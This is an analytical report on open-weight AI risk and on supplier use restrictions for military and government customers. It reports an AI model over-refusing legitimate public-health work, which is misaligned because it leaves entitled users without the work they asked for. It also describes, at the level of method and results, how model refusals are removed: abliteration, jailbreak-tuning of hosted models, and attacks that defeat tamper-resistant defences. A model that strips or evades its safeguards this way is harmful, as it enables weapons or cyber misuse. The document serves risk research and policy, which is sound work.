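Most users who want a model without refusals do not need to fine-tune one, because other people have already published such models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which run on consumer hardware. With merged models and harmful datasets, the total came to 12,360 repositories. New originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

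The copies make it hard to withdraw an altered model. After the count, an account that had published 936 of them disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that other copies remain elsewhere. About 57 percent of the altered models derive from Western originals and 38 percent from Chinese ones, so if only one of the two leading AI states stopped its companies from publishing weights, people could still alter and share the other's models.

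These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories, nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, and many repositories hold the same weights in different formats. An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different method and found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only about 17 percent of those uncensored models as breaking its content policy. Both counts show a large and growing supply.

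Refusals can still be removed from newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), whose title uses a slang term for this removal, finds that it has not become uniformly harder, and that nine of the ten base models studied already had public versions with refusals removed. The developer's terms for one model forbid users to override its safety filters. The researchers therefore withheld their altered versions of that model, although other people had already published theirs.

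There is less evidence about what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one, and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other 75 percent could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The count gives little indication of how many people these applications have harmed.

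In a 2026 pilot, counter-terrorism specialists put requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 replies. About a third of the replies gave real help beyond what a web search would have found. Two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Among the unaltered models, whether a model was open or closed did not predict how safe it was, and an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi ranked near the top alongside Anthropic's closed Claude.

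The pilot also found that compliance varied between 17 and 42 percent for the same technical content, depending on the purpose the user gave. A supplier that verifies its customers can often check the stated purpose, but a model cannot. The specialists have separately recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers all kinds of AI tools and does not show how often attackers used altered open-weight models. When someone runs a model on a private machine, perhaps no one else has a record of what they asked it.

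### Tamper-resistant training

A developer could try to make the refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes little progress. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous subjects so that it can no longer answer coherently about them.

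Developers of these defences often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but outside attackers have been much more successful than those reports suggest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best defence under outside attack lasted several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights after a small batch of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The results probably differ partly because each defence is trained against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different kind.

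*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that attackers can get past some defences against fine-tuning without doing any fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a few dozen training examples can undo current defences within minutes. Tamper-resistant training may deter a casual user, but it does not yet give a supplier a sound basis for publishing a model that would be dangerous if it stopped refusing harmful requests.

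### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages. A simple search flagged documents with several technical terms associated with the hazardous subject, and more than 90 percent of documents passed without being flagged. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to exclude. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining collection. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

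They then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring out the hazardous knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking. This fits the two-stage account of training, because the filtered models had little hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

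But filtering failed when the information was supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped on this test, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the documents are easy to find, the attacker could read them without the model, which limits how much the model helps. That limit applies less to an attacker who has the documents but cannot understand them.

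Even 10,000 steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms, since the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle, because the harmless stand-in materials they used had cost more than $200,000 to create and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this would stop anyone. The answer probably depends on the attacker. A criminal group may find such data hard to assemble, but a state with its own weapons scientists could produce it, so filtering looks more useful against third-party misuse than against diversion by a recipient government.

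Evidence from other groups suggests that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge but not for broader tendencies, such as producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. Casper and colleagues also doubt how much it can help in cybersecurity, where attack and defence require much the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models, mainly with multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how well their result will hold for far larger ones.

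The UK AI Security Institute nonetheless considers data curation one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with audits that give testers full access to the model. This is not an independent endorsement, because the institute's researchers helped carry out the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but the institute also cites work at Anthropic with similar results.

Filtering may suit a controlled transfer better than a release, because a developer publishing weights has to choose one level of knowledge for everyone. The biology that is filtered out has legitimate uses, such as vaccine development. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could host a filtered model and connect only trusted users to a separate database of the sensitive material. A public-health laboratory could then have the information while other customers did not.

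### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models for several years. Before the release, it tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

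"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes how OpenAI researchers first trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment to the training, the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

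In biology, scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version exceeded the approximate score of human experts. The altered version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored below o3, one of the company's leading closed models, on every measure but one, where it led by one point. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same.

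Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused the test exercises, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear benefit, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The apparent conflict with *Deep Ignorance* may arise because halving a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it, and a model may learn most of the important facts from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues conclude more cautiously that filtering can work but depends on how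 developers do it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI also argued that other open-weight models already performed at or near the same level on most of the biological tests.

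The trained-in refusals therefore did not support the case for release against this attacker. OpenAI relied on the model being too weak to add much danger even without them, a judgement that would have to be made again for every stronger model. The company was also assessing its own product, and its researchers acknowledge that better tools or more training data might have drawn out greater ability. However, they did not give rival open models the same harmful fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do.

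Still, of the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from tests of this kind, according to a review of the models' documentation by Casper and colleagues. Documentation for six of the ten mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers may have done unpublished work, but a government deciding whether to rely on such a model could not have known about it.

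### Tracing copies and holding part of the model back

If determined users can remove a model's safeguards, its developer might still want to trace the altered copies. Watermarks hidden in the weights can help identify a model, and statistical comparisons can sometimes show that one model descends from another. But according to Casper and colleagues, ordinary changes such as compression, merging or fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Tracing also identifies the model, not the person using it, so a supplier could seldom use it to determine whether a recipient state had broken a promise.

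Casper and colleagues also describe arrangements between hosting and full release. A developer can give users some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the complete model without contacting the developer. This would preserve monitoring and recall while letting the recipient do part of the computing. It also slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data continually, and researchers do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Publishing weights in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's help is further from practical use, because current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

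### Hosted models with fine-tuning access

Even if the supplier keeps the weights, customers may be able to remove the model's safeguards if they can fine-tune it over a network. Several companies sell this service, in which a customer uploads examples and the company trains a private version on its own servers. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from a hosted commercial model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of a few dollars.

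Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, repeated the exercise on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6 percent on a test of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were. Afterwards, all three scored above 80 percent. The fuller account, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), concludes that the attack removed the safeguards entirely. The attack had much the same effect on an open-weight model from DeepSeek. On this evidence, a model's own refusals gave no more protection when the model was hosted with unrestricted fine-tuning than when its weights were published.

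The companies could have done more to protect the hosted models. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks, though perhaps not more sophisticated ones. A customer's fine-tuning cannot change this filter because it is separate from the model, but someone running a downloaded model can leave it out. A hosting company also knows which account ordered the fine-tuning, can test the altered model before putting it into service, and can delete it later.

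Screening the customer's examples is a weaker protection. Some companies in the experiment already screened examples, and the attack still succeeded. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem, and the Llama results suggest that even benign data can weaken a model's refusals. A supplier would therefore also need to test the fine-tuned model and run a separate filter while people use it.

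These restrictions make it harder for a recipient to adapt a model to its own languages, laws and health system. The supplier could do the fine-tuning for the recipient, but it would then see the training data, which may include medical records or government files. Fine-tuning at a disconnected site in the recipient's own data centre would protect that data, but the supplier could then inspect the altered model only if the recipient let its testers in.

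## Use restrictions on military users, for Llama in China and Claude at the Pentagon

Fine-tuning easily removes a published model's refusals, so a developer that wants to keep the model out of certain kinds of work has little to rely on except the licence. A supplier in a controlled transfer can write the same restriction into a contract and may also have some means of enforcing it. A state's armed forces are a hard test of either document because they have strong reasons to want the forbidden uses and little fear of legal action by a supplier.

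A use restriction can take three forms. The first is a written promise by the user not to do something, which the supplier can enforce only in court, if at all. The second adds inspection, so the supplier can see enough of what the user does to notice a breach. The third is a technical block, such as a classifier that stops the request, which makes the forbidden use fail whether or not the user still accepts the rule. Peaceful-use pledges in nuclear trade began as promises with little inspection, and suppliers added more inspection after India's 1974 test.

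### The Llama licence and ChatBIT

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". If a user broke the terms, Meta could terminate the licence, and the user then had to delete the model. Under the licence, disputes went to California courts. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Llama 3's policy also bars military applications.

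In a June 2024 paper, six researchers from three Chinese institutions described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024), the researchers wanted a tool that could gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* adds that they fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogues and did not specify exactly how the army would use it. The paper is good evidence that military researchers ignored Llama 2's licence, but not that any unit relied on ChatBIT in the field.

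Meta replied that military use broke its terms, and there was not much more it could do. Terminating the licence would have obliged the researchers to delete their copy, but they had already ignored the licence. A Californian judgment would have been very hard to enforce against a foreign army's institutes. Meta also could not disable a model running on someone else's computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the case as its example of how weakly licence terms bind the users of open weights.

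Meta also had no way to detect the breach. Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its developers published a paper about it, and an institute that wanted secrecy could have done the same work without Meta finding out.

In November 2024, a few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The weights were already public, so the change affected only whether they had permission to use the model. The earlier ban had probably constrained American defence contractors more than the PLA, because Meta could sue the contractors and they employ lawyers to read licences.

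The harm is easy to overstate, because Llama 2 13B was a small model and already old when Reuters reported the story, and China has capable AI developers of its own. According to Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". But he was talking about the close collaboration between Chinese and American scientists, which a better licence would not have changed.

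### What Claude's military terms could enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic supplies these models through partner companies. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued this ruling in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic later brought.

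Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and making users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards were much weaker. Their software gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The usage policy for the department was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but the California court described this as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. To change anything, it had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before accepting.

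The military version of Claude was closer to a disconnected on-site deployment than to the hosted service Claude is best known as. Its use restriction, like Llama's, was a promise. Unlike Meta, Anthropic knew who had made the promise and could withhold the next model if the Pentagon broke it.

Technical blocks can also stop legitimate work by government experts. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Such problems with blocks designed for the general public help explain why a government might ask for a version without them.

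### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued for keeping the surveillance ban because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect too little. It argued for keeping the ban on autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough. Its chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had offered to help improve the reliability of such weapons and the department had not accepted. Better models could therefore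 remove part of the objection to autonomous weapons but would probably strengthen the objection to surveillance.

The department argued that it should decide how it uses the AI it buys. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The department's position has serious arguments behind it. Congress and the courts can hold a defence secretary to account, whereas nobody elects the executives of an AI company. A military that accepted each supplier's moral limits might also end up with different rules for every piece of software.

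Anthropic answered that it had never wanted a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The department disputed this. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. If that account is right, the offer weakened Anthropic's position, because granting exceptions by phone would involve the company in military operations in a way that a fixed rule would not.

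Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label would treat Claude as a danger to national security, while compelling Anthropic to supply it would imply that it was essential.

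Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, though Anthropic itself would continue to serve the department for up to six months. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

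Within days, other government agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the housing finance regulator, stopped doing business with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The rulings on the designation

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each law has its own route of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Lin suspended all three in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

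Much of the ruling depended on what Anthropic could technically do. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly.

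But the ruling did not restore the restrictions. Lin stressed that the department could choose any AI vendor, and the earlier suspension had expressly left the department free to switch vendors. A supplier can therefore win almost everything in court and still be unable to hold a government customer to a use restriction.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one.

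Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The warning applies even if Anthropic has no remote switch, because a model's training alone can make it refuse a request in the middle of an operation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called such models "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

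The worry about black boxes seems a weak reason to single out one supplier, since the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other model of its kind. The government distrusted Anthropic in particular, and the judges disagreed about whether that distrust was a security judgement or a punishment.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the department may exclude Claude from its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks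 the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The government continued to seek Anthropic's newest models during the dispute. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy Mythos. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Department of Defense, whose head had declared Anthropic a security risk.

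In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, traces the loss to White House restrictions, imposed the same month as the government's export directive on Anthropic's models. The access ended because of the government's own decision, not because Anthropic enforced a usage policy.

Anthropic got very little bargaining power from the written restrictions and much more from Mythos, a model that agencies badly wanted. Demand for Mythos brought senior White House officials into talks with Amodei on 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had said that the government would never do business with the company again.

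### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are essentially the uses Anthropic refused to permit.

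OpenAI conceded more on paper. Its contract permits use "for all lawful purposes", and most of its limits restate existing law. The ban on letting the model control autonomous weapons by itself applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department stopped requiring human control, the ban would seem to no longer apply.

OpenAI says this cannot happen because the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the directive on testing autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the wording on human control refers to policy in general, without a date. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but a government that had changed its mind could easily argue that the undated wording refers to whatever policy is current.

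On 2 March the two sides added stronger language on surveillance. The department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves out unintended surveillance, and one of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

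OpenAI relies much more on how it delivers the model. It provides the model only through the cloud and says it has "full discretion" over the safeguards, including classifiers it runs and can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the department, and OpenAI could end the contract after a breach. OpenAI argues that these arrangements make its red lines more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. That comparison looks fair given what Lin found about Claude Gov.

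It is less certain whether the arrangements are strong enough. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need a copy of the model on the weapon, which the agreement does not allow. That restriction rules out a drone that carries the model and has lost its radio link, but it does not obviously rule out a connected weapon that takes instructions from a remote model, or a cloud model that picks targets for another system to strike. For those cases, OpenAI depends on its classifiers and staff.

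Surveillance is even harder for a classifier to recognise. An analyst searching a large set of phone records for one foreign agent may send much the same requests as an analyst monitoring Americans in bulk. The two cases differ in whose records they are and what authority the analyst has. Cleared staff could ask about both, if the department lets them see enough.

OpenAI was also describing a system it had not yet fully put in place. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI's models were not yet available on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater", and he later apologised for the message. Amodei was a competitor writing within hours of losing the government's business, and OpenAI had just won it, so neither company's judgment is very reliable without evidence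 of how the safeguards have performed.

| | Llama 2 licence | Claude Gov contract | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On the user's computers | On systems run by the department or its contractors | In the cloud, with safeguards run by OpenAI |
| Form of restriction | Promise | Promise | Promise, with some inspection and some technical blocks |
| How the supplier could learn of a breach | From a published paper or a leak | From the department, a contractor or a leak | From its classifiers and cleared staff |
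| What the supplier could do next | End the licence on paper | Withhold the next model | Block requests or end the service |

The department allowed OpenAI roughly the same power that it said it feared Anthropic had. OpenAI's classifiers could stop a request during an operation, whereas Anthropic had no access to a model once it was deployed. One explanation is that the department was retaliating against Anthropic, as Lin found. Another is that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", so the department could regard the classifiers as enforcing the department's rules rather than OpenAI's. It is unclear from the published extracts what would happen if OpenAI blocked a use that the department considered lawful.

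### When the user no longer agrees

A military user's promise to follow restrictions can still be useful. Claude's restrictions stood for about two years, and the Pentagon eventually asked Anthropic to remove them even though it could have ignored them without the company noticing. This suggests that written terms have some influence on a government whose officials and contractors expect to answer to lawyers. But a promise lasts only as long as the state is willing to keep it or its own courts are willing to enforce it. The Pentagon withdrew its acceptance of Claude's restrictions, and the PLA's researchers had never accepted Llama's in any meaningful sense.

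A supplier would learn of a breach through inspection, but a military may treat the inspection itself as a threat. One of Michael's complaints was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. If one question from a supplier can contribute to a finding that it is a security risk, a supplier with regular access to records of military use should expect much stronger resistance.

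Only a technical block works without the user's consent, and it stops only the request. A government can still switch to another supplier, as Hegseth pointed out to Anthropic, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. A single company's restriction is therefore much weaker than one that all the leading suppliers share. OpenAI asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI, which might have created a common minimum, although a low one if the contract's wording set the standard.

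A state with legal authority over the supplier can also compel it. The Defense Production Act threat was meant to do this, and hosted access would not have protected the supplier, because the computers and the people running them are within the government's reach. The designation also served as a warning to other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior process.

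A foreign recipient could not force an American supplier to serve it or shut the company out of the American market, so a block on a hosted model should bind a small state far better than it would bind the Pentagon. This would make the conditions in an AI bargain lopsided. The United States could hold recipients to their limits through the companies that serve them, but recipients could not rely on those companies to hold the United States to its own. If the leading AI states also promised not to use AI in certain ways, other governments would need a way to check compliance that did not depend on a supplier's usage policy.

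## Customer verification in the European Union's access to Claude Mythos

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could punish the company and turn to another supplier. The European Union (EU) had much less power over Anthropic in spring 2026, when it asked for access to Claude Mythos, which the company supplied only to organisations it had chosen. The talks ended in a controlled transfer to a foreign public body. The case tests customer verification, the supplier's check on who gets access.

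### From Project Glasswing to ENISA

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker could use the same ability to break into those systems, so Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers found them.

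Most early members were American. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports the resulting European complaint that Mythos had found flaws in software used by European banks and governments, but no EU institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. Anthropic and the European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case. Around 1 June Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An ENISA spokesperson said, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed."

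On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them mainly because, for most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had also received access, although ENISA's own statement suggests that it had been offered access but had no working account.

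The offer stalled on 12 June, when the American government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. ENISA was not among them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions.

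ENISA still had to wait until September for access. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that the two sides had spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, and that the agency still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The export restrictions were in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and ENISA's access, so they explain only part of the delay.

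### What the public knows about ENISA's terms

The public knows which agency received access, which version it received and which it did not, but the Commission declined to describe the other terms. A journalist at The Next Web guessed at three likely sticking points: where the data would be held, how ENISA could share findings with member states, and which systems it could test. Another government that wanted ENISA's terms would not know what to ask for. By contrast, American nuclear cooperation agreements go to Congress, where other governments can read them and ask for the same treatment.

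The White House's role is only partly public. Anthropic said it had worked with the American government for several weeks before the June expansion. After the restrictions ended, it was coordinating with the government on admitting international partners, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. It is not publicly known whether American officials approved or changed ENISA's terms.

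The EU also did not publicly promise anything about its own AI policy in return. Asked about wider technology talks with the United States, Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The known dispute was over ENISA's use of the model, so this was a controlled transfer but not an AI bargain. It is better evidence of how a supplier gives a foreign public body access than of what a state would concede to get it.

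### Four layers of checks

Verification lets a supplier offer the same model with different safeguards to different people, which a developer that publishes weights cannot do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, the version current in November 2026, and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted organisations can use Mythos for more of that work.

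Anthropic picked Glasswing's first members. In October 2026 the company opened a wider scheme to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme's three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing tools that exploit flaws | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
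| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays | None |

Glasswing members move to the top tier. If ENISA moved with them, its access should now extend to Mythos 5.1 and later versions, which every tier includes.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels as of May: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group that carries out authorised attacks as tests. OpenAI trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Safeguards against some harmful activities, such as stealing passwords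 or deploying malware, still apply to verified users.

Anthropic and OpenAI both check the organisation first. Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number. To qualify for the second tier, a firm that tests other companies' defences must also show a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead qualify with a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and warns that buying its services does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

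An approved organisation may employ thousands of people who do not need the model, so the next check is on staff. In Anthropic's upper two tiers, only members of the team named in the application can use the model, and the employer must confirm that it runs background checks. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose special access until the organisation is back within the limit.

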